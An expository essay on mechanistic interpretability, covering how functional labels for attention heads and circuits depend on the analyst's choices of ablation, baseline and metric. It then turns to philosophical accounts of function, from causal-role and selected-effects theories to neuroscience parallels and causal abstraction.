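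A second version of the method tries to separate two ways of specifying a task, by examples and by instruction. The researchers trained gates on five word tasks, such as giving antonyms, so that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would fail when a prompt showed ten examples but succeed when it gave an instruction. On a sixth task, accuracy with ten examples also fell to zero. The gates had therefore suppressed something the model needs in order to learn from examples on all these tasks, which is evidence for a general operation. But the separation was incomplete. When the task was turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 21%, so some of the suppressed heads were probably needed for both kinds of prompt.

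### Naming the range of a label

A label should name the range of inputs over which someone has tested it. The table applies this to some of the labels above.

| Short label | Label with its tested range |
|---|---|
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to in IOI sentences |
| Canceller | Works against the right answer on two families of number rules in small Pythia models |
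| Fact 1 head | Responds to whichever of two numbered graph facts the model is looking for |
| Entrainment heads for capitals | Promote copied answers, most strongly for capitals but also for other relations |

A label that names the range of inputs it covers can still describe a broad role. McDougall and colleagues could justify a broader label for head 10.7 because they had studied it on ordinary text. Such tests can also show that a label is too broad. A head in Pythia-160M labelled a "previous-token head" attended most to the previous token in only 42% of texts. Running a component on new prompts is enough to test whether a description of its behaviour still holds. Moving its activations into another prompt, as Quirke did, tests the stronger claim that the component can perform its role there.

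## How much does a label depend on the analyst's choices?

To find out what a component does, an analyst has to choose what range of inputs to use, what to compare the component with, how to intervene and what to measure. Together these choices form a causal window. The experiment won't detect effects outside this window, however carefully the analyst runs it.

| Part of the window | Some of the options |
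|---|---|
| Inputs | IOI sentences, or ordinary text |
| Contrasting baseline | The same sentence with one name changed, three unrelated names, or random noise |
| Kind of intervention | Zero ablation, mean ablation, patching or steering |
| Layers and positions changed together | One layer or several, one token position or all of them |
| Direct or total effect | Only what reaches the logits directly, or also what passes through later layers |
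| Outcome | Logit difference, probability, or whether the answer changes |
| Distance downstream | The next layer, the next token, or a whole generated answer |

In an invented example, head A adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. Head B, a few layers later, reads A's output and subtracts 1.5 from the same logit. Without A, head B does nothing, and the right answer has the same logit as the main wrong answer. The table shows five ways to measure A's effect.

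| What the analyst measures | Effect of head A | Label it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, compared with a prompt on which A writes nothing | +2 | "Promotes the right answer" |
| Total effect, same comparison | +0.5 | "Helps slightly" |
| Effect on what B writes, same comparison | −1.5 | "Triggers suppression of the answer" |
| Total effect, compared with a prompt that has the same right answer | 0 | "Irrelevant" |
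| Total effect on the logit difference, compared with a prompt for which the wrong answer is right | +1 | "Helps choose between the answers" |

In the fourth row, A writes the same thing on both prompts, so swapping its output changes nothing. In the last row, the swap makes A promote the wrong answer, and B then suppresses that answer. The logit difference goes from +0.5 to −0.5, a change of 1.

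All five measurements are correct, and the labels conflict only if the analyst leaves out how each number was measured. The label "writes the right answer, most of which a later head cancels" fits every row. But an analyst who looked only at total effects could not have written that label, and one who patched A and B together would see a net effect of 0.5 and no sign of the cancellation.

### Changing the span, the baseline or the metric

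Causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used to locate facts, restores the original activations in several neighbouring layers at once. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda tested how much this matters in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together gave a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high, respectively, as restoring the layers one at a time and adding up their effects. The peak for single layers was fairly weak.

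They suggest two reasons. Restoring a whole block stops corrupted information from spreading inside it, and the layers may do something jointly that none does alone. Either way, the result supports a claim about the block, not about the layer at its centre.

The choice of baseline mattered even more. Meng and colleagues corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's name. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the name with a similar one, such as "the Colosseum" in place of "the Eiffel Tower", the peak around layer 16 was no longer prominent. Across block sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

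Noise may have this effect because it puts the model into states that never occur in ordinary use. On IOI sentences, the name movers normally place 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Changing the repeated name from "John" to "Mary" makes them attend to "John" instead, but noise left their attention divided between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although this duplicate token head helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible, but they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing words gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

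The heads that patching finds also depend on which words the analyst replaces. Corrupting the second "John" changes which name occurs twice, so patching traces that information, and this revealed at most one of the three name movers. Corrupting "Mary" and the first "John" changes the names themselves, so patching picks out the heads that copy them, and this revealed all three name movers with almost every technique.

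Analysts can miss a component because of the metric they choose. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", the model gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03 as the next word. A head could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03, and detection required a drop of 0.027. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, lowered it by 0.022, so it went undetected. They did detect the head when they used logit difference, which has no such floor.

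The choice of metric also changed conclusions about token positions. Restoring MLP layers at the last token of a subject's name had 4.33 times as much effect as restoring them at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. The evidence that a model recalls facts at the last token of the subject is therefore much stronger when effects are measured by probability.

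### Ablations that test different tasks

Testing a whole circuit involves even more choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six, including whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what to replace them with, and which token positions to ablate. No two of the seven earlier papers they compared had made the same six choices.

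They then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced all other heads with averages at specified token positions and reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Other reasonable settings gave scores from below 0%, where the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, to above 100%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, and ablating at every token position lowered it. The proposed circuit consists of connections at particular positions, and the setting that best matched it gave a median score well over 100%.

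A circuit's score, its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, also depends on whether the analyst averages across sentences before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Scores on individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many of the sentences.

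Some of these differences arise because the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues show this with a small network built to run a known program, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". One connection supplies a head with the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation deletes the positions and makes it look essential.

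Earlier researchers had included this connection in the "true" circuit but searched for the circuit by swapping activations between prompts, so their three search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, and had all three methods score connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly. The same reasoning applies to language models. Zero ablation on IOI sentences also removes the information that a name should come next, while mean ablation keeps it and so tests only how the model chooses between the names.

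Later checks on other circuits have given mixed results. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in a small circuit, found its circuits by swapping in activations from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation instead, the circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B.

Makou and colleagues tested their copying circuits in two ways. One test kept only the selected connections. The other, which is closer to common practice, kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. Much of the accuracy attributed to a circuit in that test therefore came from connections outside the circuit.

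Li and Subramani found that their main conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation, but that the circuits depended heavily on the search method. Two methods of scoring components produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by 0.23 on average, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. One method, EAP-IG, produced circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. Anyone comparing circuits from two papers could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

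Some findings hold across different ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model learn from examples to add one to every sum. The model went back to ordinary addition under zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement tailored to each prompt. Together, the three results support a label better than any one of them alone, because each ablation disturbs the model in a different way.

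### Thousands of versions of one analysis

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documents describing the system's general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task to test whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same explanation.

Mahale combined seven choices, taking every option from published software:

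- the method for finding the circuit (seven options)
- the kind of ablation (seven)
- the source of the corrupted prompts (four, for the ablations that use them)
- the metric (four)
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random sample of prompts (five)

This gave 18,480 specifications (complete sets of choices). One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840. For 8,279 of these (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a claim about where most of the circuit lies and how large it is, such as "late layers, sparse". Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment.

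The main result is the flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen specifications give different claims. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications give claim $c$, it is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If six of ten analysts say "early" and four say "late", 42 of the 90 ordered pairs of analysts agree (30 on "early" and 12 on "late"). The other 48 disagree, so the flip rate is 48/90, or 53%.

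Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%, against a maximum of about 89% for the nine different claims that occurred. The two most common claims placed the same behaviour in the same model at opposite ends of the network. "Early layers, distributed" came from 41.1% of the specifications, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28.5%.

The table shows how much analysts still disagree when they all make the same choice on one point, and when circuit size can't contribute to the disagreement.

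| What the analysts have in common | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Method for finding the circuit | 70.2% |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Nothing, but claims leave out size | 57.3% |
| Circuits of equal size, and claims leave out size | 27.1% |

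Agreeing on the metric reduces disagreement the most, but more than half of the pairs still disagree. Agreeing on several choices together could reduce it much more. The last row shows that a large part of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. But the 27.1% average for equal-sized pairs includes the largest circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all led to the same claim. Among circuits of up to 2,000 edges, Mahale's figures for each size imply that about 45% of equal-sized pairs disagree.

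The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges. The low overlap would matter less if the circuits were different samples of one mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found for copying, so Mahale compared the circuits' answers sentence by sentence. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracy (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where zero means chance agreement). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

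Many of the circuits can hardly do the task, which weakens that conclusion. A third of them have only 10 edges, and accuracy at the smallest size was about 51%, close to chance for a choice between two names. Two circuits that perform at chance will agree only by chance, whatever mechanism they came from. Such circuits may have survived partly because 52% of the specifications that produced a claim used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit rather than what the circuit can do alone. Few analysts would report a circuit that performs at chance, so 73.2% probably overstates the disagreement between explanations that anyone would defend.

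Some of the choices, such as whether to use zero or mean ablation, also change the question the analyst is answering, so the different results don't conflict. But a regulator can't tell from a filed claim such as "late layers, sparse" which question the analyst asked.

Among circuits of equal size, 27.5% of Mahale's pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, so Mahale's circuits are not arbitrary. The study covers one model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it.

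Mahale's claims are about where a circuit is and how large it is, not what its components do, and this is their main limit for functional labels. In Wang and colleagues' account of the IOI task, duplicate token heads work in layers 0 and 3 and name movers in layers 9 and 10. An analyst whose circuit contains mostly duplicate token heads will say "early", and one whose circuit contains mostly name movers will say "late", yet both could label every head correctly. Mahale's study shows that a claim like "this behaviour happens in the late layers" depends heavily on the analyst's choices, but it didn't test whether a label like "name mover" does.

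### Two published accounts of the same networks

Analysts can also disagree about what part of a network does. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about small networks trained to combine the elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members. One example of a group is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means carrying out one and then the other.

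In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that a network that combines two rearrangements represents each one as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and picks the rearrangement that matches the product. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that the neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move object 1 to place 5. Each of the two inputs contributes a number to a neuron, and the numbers cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to the neuron's set. An active neuron is therefore evidence that the answer is outside its set, and combining this evidence across many neurons leaves only one answer.

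Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well. They also predicted that reversing the sign of one input's numbers would stop them cancelling with the other input's, while reversing both would not reduce accuracy. When they tested this, accuracy fell to 0% with one sign reversed and stayed at 100% with both reversed.

A third group, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had correctly described properties of single neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine. In their account, each neuron uses a pair of vectors from a small set, and the matrices from the first account only rearrange the vectors in that set, which explains both earlier observations. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network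 for which the coset account cannot be true, and the results were in the same direction as in the original experiments. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, their results support it only weakly.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. A good explanation should allow a high guarantee in less time. Across 100 networks, the program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and it took about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, many of which turned out to depart from the explanation. The program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't refute the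 coset account, because their translation of it into a program may have been too pessimistic.

Lan and colleagues say that methodological inconsistencies made the two original papers impossible to compare. The third paper also suggests a simpler reason: each group found a real pattern in the neurons and mistook it for the whole algorithm. Using the same settings would not have prevented that mistake. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results after publication, and trace the assumptions each claim depends on. They have not yet built or tested it.

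### Stating the choices

Other proposals concern what researchers should report in their papers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the class of interventions that defines it, and the equivalence class (all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well).

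For head A in the invented example, the estimand could be the average change in the right answer's logit when the analyst removes A's contribution and later heads' outputs change in response. To remove it, the analyst would replace A's output with its output on prompts where it writes nothing. The result, 0.5, is compatible with A adding 2 and a later head removing 1.5, and also with A adding 0.5 and no later head responding, so both explanations belong to the equivalence class. Measuring A's direct effect would distinguish them.

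Joshi and colleagues also sort claims into three levels and argue that evidence for one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. They use a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

| Level | Question | What a positive result does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | That this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | That this is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attacks |
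| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where an attack succeeded, which change would have made the model refuse? | That the same change works on other prompts |

On this scheme, a feature label with a high detection score has evidence at the first level, and a circuit found by ablation has evidence at the second. Joshi and colleagues consider claims at the third level largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too strong for a specified edit, since anyone can rerun the prompt with one activation changed. Their view is more convincing for questions such as what the model would have done if it had recognised the request as harmful, because nobody knows which edit would change only that recognition.

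Stating one setting precisely doesn't show how much the result depends on it, so several researchers also recommend reporting results for more than one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effects of fixed sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions, without assuming that one circuit will hold for every intervention. Mahale proposes a formal rule in which the analyst lists all the defensible settings, runs them, and makes a claim only if a large enough share of the results agree. The loosest version requires 80% agreement, but the most common IOI claim reached 41.1%.

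Such a rule is most useful for choices that shouldn't matter, such as the sample of prompts. When two settings measure different things, as direct and total effects do, the analyst should report both results instead of counting how many support the label. Agreement across settings also doesn't show that a label is broad enough, since every setting in a study of IOI sentences could support the narrow label "negative name mover". Several explanations can still fit the evidence equally well after the analyst has fixed every setting.

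Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that abstracts should say whether a paper makes a causal claim and how it supports it. The main text should list the claim's assumptions, offer a test or a possible refutation for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For the IOI circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains all the routes to the answer, that patching doesn't activate unused routes, and that logit difference captures the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues' work on unused routes shows why the second assumption needs checking.

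In May 2026 Lin and Liu published an audit of how ten well-known papers support their causal claims. None had a section on the assumptions behind those claims, although six discussed some assumptions. The other four stated none. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the causal claim, and another three partly did so. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 substituted a score for stated assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the two people who classified the papers.

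The larger audit adds little to the first finding, because its coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have seen a section of the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa 0.26). The ten-paper audit is better evidence because it covered the main text, but one person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu did not choose the papers at random. Their summaries also contain at least one error, giving the IOI circuit 10 attention heads instead of 26. This audit supports the claim that some of the field's most influential papers don't state their assumptions, but it can't show how common this is.

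## Does the function belong to the network or to the description?

Analysts who ask different questions about the same attention head can give it different labels. This may mean that functions exist only in the descriptions and that the network contains only numbers and arithmetic. Philosophers of biology have similarly long debated what makes one effect of a body part its function and another a side effect.

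### Two accounts of function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Biologists say its function is to pump, although the sound is just as real and doctors find it useful. Philosophers have two main ways of explaining the difference.

On the causal-role account, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, a part's function is its contribution to whichever capacity of the larger system someone wants to explain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, researchers explain the capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones and then showing which physical parts have them. The work on indirect object identification (IOI) follows this pattern by describing a simple procedure and identifying the attention heads that supposedly carry out its steps.

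Ruth Millikan objected that this account cannot separate functions from side effects such as the heart's sound. Cummins agreed and replied that there is no objective way to separate them. The heart functions as a pump relative to the capacity to circulate blood and as a noise maker relative to the capacity to make sounds, and researchers' interests determine which capacity they explain.

Cummins added that an explanation is interesting only if the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole system's capacity and different in kind. Dirt that acts as a one-way valve in a pipe fails this test, because obstructing liquid is neither simpler than controlling its flow nor really different from it. Critics find the restriction vague, but it identifies a common weakness in labels. Saying that a head "helps produce the right answer" explains little, because it only repeats the capacity that the circuit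 was supposed to explain.

Millikan, Karen Neander and Justin Garson defend the selected-effects account, in which a part's function is the effect that led selection to favour it. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because those hearts made a sound, so the heart's function is to pump. On this account, functions depend on history and not on anyone's interests. The account also explains how a part can malfunction, since a damaged heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping.

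Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, point out a drawback of the selected-effects account. If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar, the new trait helps the bacterium survive but has no function until selection has acted on it. They prefer a third account, in which a function is a regular contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. To apply this account to a language model, an analyst would first have to say what the model's goals are.

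### One head under both accounts

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small has had two labels, "negative name mover" and "copy suppression". On the causal-role account, both labels can be correct, because the head works against the model's capacity to complete IOI sentences and contributes to its capacity to make well-calibrated predictions.

On the selected-effects account, this head's function depends on why training produced it. IOI sentences are probably a tiny fraction of the training text, whereas a model can assign too much probability to repeating a word almost anywhere. Copy suppression is therefore the better candidate for the head's function.

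The accounts also differ on features in random networks, such as the one that fired on "trainers" in Heap and colleagues' study. Such a feature has no selected function, because no training produced it. It could still have a causal role if someone wanted to explain how the random network keeps different words apart.

The two accounts of function also differ on the unused routes that Makelov and colleagues described, where swapping activations changes the output through a direction that the network doesn't use on real inputs. Training cannot have selected the direction for this effect, because the effect never occurred during training. But the direction does have a causal role if the capacity being explained is the network's response to researchers' edits.

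Two networks could in principle have identical weights even if one was trained and the other drew its weights at random. They would behave identically, but only the trained one would have selected functions. This difference doesn't matter for predicting or controlling a network, but it does matter for determining whether training taught a model to deceive, because that depends on the model's history.

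### Does training count as selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the function belongs to the network. They address theories on which a system's internal states can represent the world only if a selective process shaped them. During training, they write, weight configurations that reduce prediction error tend to persist, much as traits that improve fitness do. The main difference is that mutations are random, while training adjusts weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They consider this difference irrelevant because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it.

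*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) adds a formal parallel between evolution and a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which success makes a response more likely. Suppose a learner gives responses A and B a weight of 5 each, so it chooses each half the time. It tries A, succeeds, and raises A's weight to 7. The chance of choosing A is now 7/12, or 58%. Likewise, if a population has five animals of type A and five of type B, and type A gains two, the chance that a randomly chosen animal is type A rises to 58%.

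The parallel is looser for gradient descent, the method that trains language models to predict text. Gradient descent has no population of competing networks. It keeps one network and changes each weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss on the current batch of text and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If selection requires rivals that leave different numbers of copies, this isn't selection. If it requires only that a part's effects explain why the part is there, gradient descent qualifies, because each weight changes according to its effect on the loss. Further experiments won't settle this, since both sides agree on what the algorithm does. But the looser requirement keeps what made the selected-effects account attractive, which is that a function explains why a part exists.

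Even if training counts as selection, the effect an analyst measures may not be the one that training selected for. Suppose that making a head slightly stronger lowers the loss by 0.5 on sentences with two names, which are 1% of the training text, and by 0.01 on everything else. An analyst will find the head fifty times as important on the sentences with two names. But those sentences contribute 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the average reduction in loss, and the rest of the text contributes 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so about two-thirds of the pressure to strengthen the head came from text the analyst didn't study.

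History can also leave a function ambiguous. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Neander's example of toads, whose visual states respond to small, dark, moving objects and helped their ancestors hunt flies. One could say that evolution favoured detecting flies or detecting small, dark, moving things. Similarly, if two properties always occur together in the training text, no gradient can favour a head for detecting one and not the other, so someone still has to choose a description.

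### What fine-tuning does to a function

Most language models go through further training after they learn to predict text. Grzankowski and colleagues use two household products to explain how this training can change a model's function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company changed the basic product to lubricate better. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that only Play-Doh gained a new function.

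They argue that language models are like Play-Doh, because developers optimise them again to answer questions and give advice. Their argument is about whole models, but it extends to parts. If fine-tuning reshapes a head because the head helps with refusing harmful requests, the head gains that function. The case is closer to WD-40 if a user merely finds a prompt that puts the head to a new use, because no weights change.

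A part that fine-tuning leaves unchanged is harder to classify. It may be irrelevant to the new objective, or it may already be so useful that any change would make the model worse. Researchers could test this by changing the part's weights slightly in each direction and measuring the loss on the fine-tuning data. If the loss rises in both directions, further training would tend to undo the change, which is a reason to say that fine-tuning maintains the part for its new effect. If the loss stays the same, fine-tuning gives the part no new function.

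### Evidence from training

Biologists can seldom observe the selection that produced an organ, so they infer it. In *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain?*, Elber-Dorozko argues that neuroscientists need such inferences because a causal role cannot explain why neurons have the properties they do. Neurons can help recognise objects only because they already respond to orientation. Saying that they respond to orientation because they help recognise objects would be like saying that mercury expands when heated because people use it in thermometers.

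Elber-Dorozko compares two cases in which neurons track the direction an animal is facing. In fruit flies, these neurons form a physical ring in which neighbouring positions correspond to neighbouring directions. This arrangement is hard to explain unless history shaped it for tracking direction. In mice, the neurons are scattered among others, and the ring appears only in a mathematical analysis of their combined activity. The mouse neurons could track direction as a by-product of some other role in navigation. Both sets of neurons could play the same causal role, so the causal-role account doesn't explain why the evidence from flies is more convincing.

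Developers of neural networks don't have to rely on such indirect evidence, because they can save copies of a network throughout training. Suppose someone claims that head 10.7 exists because it corrects overconfident copying. Three kinds of evidence would support the claim:

- Saved copies show the head beginning to suppress copying while this was lowering the loss.
- Gradients from text with overconfident repetition account for most of the change in the head's weights.
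- A network trained on text that offers no benefit from copy suppression doesn't develop such a head.

The last is the strongest evidence because it changes the supposed cause, but it takes too much compute for large models. Timing alone is weaker evidence. In Goldstein and Levinstein's account of a network trained on modular addition, for example, the network first memorised its training examples, then learned a general method, and later lost the parts that stored memorised answers. This order suggests that training came to favour the general method, but it doesn't show which effect of each part caused training to keep or remove it. Ablating or patching the finished network can't show that either.

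### The same problem in neuroscience

Neuroscientists also alter parts of circuits and infer functions from the results. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) examines experiments on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Researchers marked the cells that were active while mice explored one place, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. When the mice returned to the first place, they froze in fear, although nothing bad had happened there. The researchers concluded that the cells store memories.

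Mace argues that much of this conclusion came from earlier research. The researchers chose the dentate gyrus because others had already reported stored memories there. At least six functions fit the results, including storing the whole memory, storing part of it, pointing to a memory stored elsewhere, and keeping similar memories apart. Storing a memory and pointing to one stored elsewhere can't both be right.

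Experiments can eliminate candidate functions one at a time, which Mace calls subtractive analysis. One research group inhibited the dentate gyrus at different stages and found that mice needed it to form a fear memory but apparently not to retrieve one. They also let some mice explore a similar, harmless place beforehand. With the dentate gyrus inhibited, these mice froze less than expected in the place where they had received shocks, while mice without the earlier visit froze more than expected in the harmless place. The researchers inferred that the dentate gyrus helps mice tell the two places apart during retrieval. A standard fear test would have missed this, so Mace recommends varying experimental tasks instead of standardising them.

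Mace identifies two obstacles to ascribing functions in this way. Neuroscientists can't hold the rest of the circuit fixed while they change one part, and they have no principled way to limit the list of candidate functions. Their interests and earlier research partly determine which candidates they test. Interpretability researchers largely avoid the first obstacle, because they can hold any activation in a network at any value. They still face the second, because an experiment on an attention head can rule out only the labels that somebody thought of. Mace remains undecided about how far to trust functional claims in neuroscience, but sees many reasons for optimism.

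In *Context and Neural Function*, Barack (2024) considers whether a part's function changes with its context. Neurons in visual area MT signal movement in some situations and depth in others. When a monkey looks at a still scene, these neurons keep the ability to signal movement even though there is none to signal. Barack distinguishes a part's competence (what it can do) from its performance in a particular situation, and competence can stay the same while performance varies.

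Some competences appear to conflict. At certain sites in a rat's nucleus accumbens, the same intervention produces eating in a quiet, home-like place and fearful behaviour in a noisy one. Barack resolves this by including the setting in the function. "Produces desire in quiet places and dread in noisy ones" describes the site correctly wherever the rat is. Unlike a change of setting, rewiring the brain can change what the site is able to do in any setting.

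For a language model, the prompt is like the rat's surroundings and the weights are like its wiring. A new prompt changes what a head does, while fine-tuning can change what it is able to do. So there is no contradiction when a head makes the right answer less likely on number problems and more likely on antonyms. But a list of what the head did on each task still gives us no way to predict what it will do on the next one.

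### The argument that causal variables are subjective

A more radical view is that analysts can never discover functions in a purely objective way, because every causal claim relies on variables that somebody chose. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers need well-defined variables before they can draw a causal graph or measure an effect.
2. Causal methods cannot supply these variables. Nobody can say whether obesity causes death, for example, without specifying what would change people's weight, because diet, surgery and illness have different effects.
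3. Each choice of variables limits which hypotheses researchers can test, and the possible choices are almost endless.
4. The only way to validate a variable is for people to look at examples and judge whether it matches the concept they had in mind.

On this view, the claim that a head makes a model truthful depends on subjective choices about what counts as truthful and what counts as changing the head. More precise interventions don't remove these choices, and automatic methods such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only move them into the design of the method.

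The proposed remedy draws on John Snow's investigation of cholera in London in 1854, when he went door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water. Interpretability researchers would define each variable in ordinary language and have a language model apply the definition, so that others could reproduce the results. People would then check samples of the variables and interventions by hand. Researchers would publish this labelling procedure along with their code.

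The first three premises are sound, and the disagreements over how to ablate the IOI circuit illustrate them. The fourth is the weakest. In the network that adds three numbers, people chose the hypotheses about what part L3 stores and the swaps that test them, but the number the network outputs after a swap doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

The premise is more plausible for a concept such as truthfulness, since someone has to judge whether the output is truthful. Even then, the remedy solves only part of the problem, because people could agree on which answers are truthful without learning whether a particular head normally makes the model's answers truthful. Wang and Veitch found that trained edits to randomly chosen heads could also make a model more truthful, and better definitions of truthfulness would not have revealed this.

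### The argument from causal abstraction

If a network's causal structure matches an algorithm's, it seems to be a fact about the network that it carries out that algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* develops this idea into a principle called "no computation without abstraction". A system $\mathcal L$ carries out an algorithm $\mathcal H$ only if there is a translation between them such that

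$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal L_i))=\text{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ in a specified set. Here $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the system's state into the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the system and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm.

The paper's main example is the task of deciding, given two pairs of items, whether the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. Two circuits that always give the right answer can work differently.

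| | Stepwise circuit | Direct circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | Whether the first pair matches | Whether the first pair matches |
| Variable 2 | Whether the second pair matches | The final answer, computed from all four items |
| Output | Whether variables 1 and 2 agree | A copy of variable 2 |

Reversing variable 1 reverses the stepwise circuit's answer but does not change the direct circuit's. This difference does not depend on what anyone wants to explain, and it is the best evidence that there are facts about how a system computes something.

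The weak step is the translation. In the direct circuit, checking whether variables 1 and 2 agree shows whether the second pair matches. With that translation, the direct circuit also satisfies the principle for the stepwise algorithm, but the corresponding interventions are strange. To make "the first pair matches" false, an experimenter has to fix variable 1 and replace the rule for variable 2 with one that depends only on the second pair. Whether the direct circuit carries out the stepwise algorithm therefore depends on whether such edits are allowed. Sutter and colleagues proved that nearly any algorithm fits if there is no limit on translations.

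The paper leans towards accepting even these cases, because the translation still specifies how to control the system in the algorithm's terms. But it adds that predicting new behaviour requires a stricter standard. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by using the stepwise algorithm in a general way, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too. A translation fitted only to shapes and faces might not cover arrows. The paper suggests that linear maps may be more useful here, and cites work in which variables found with such maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in another currency.

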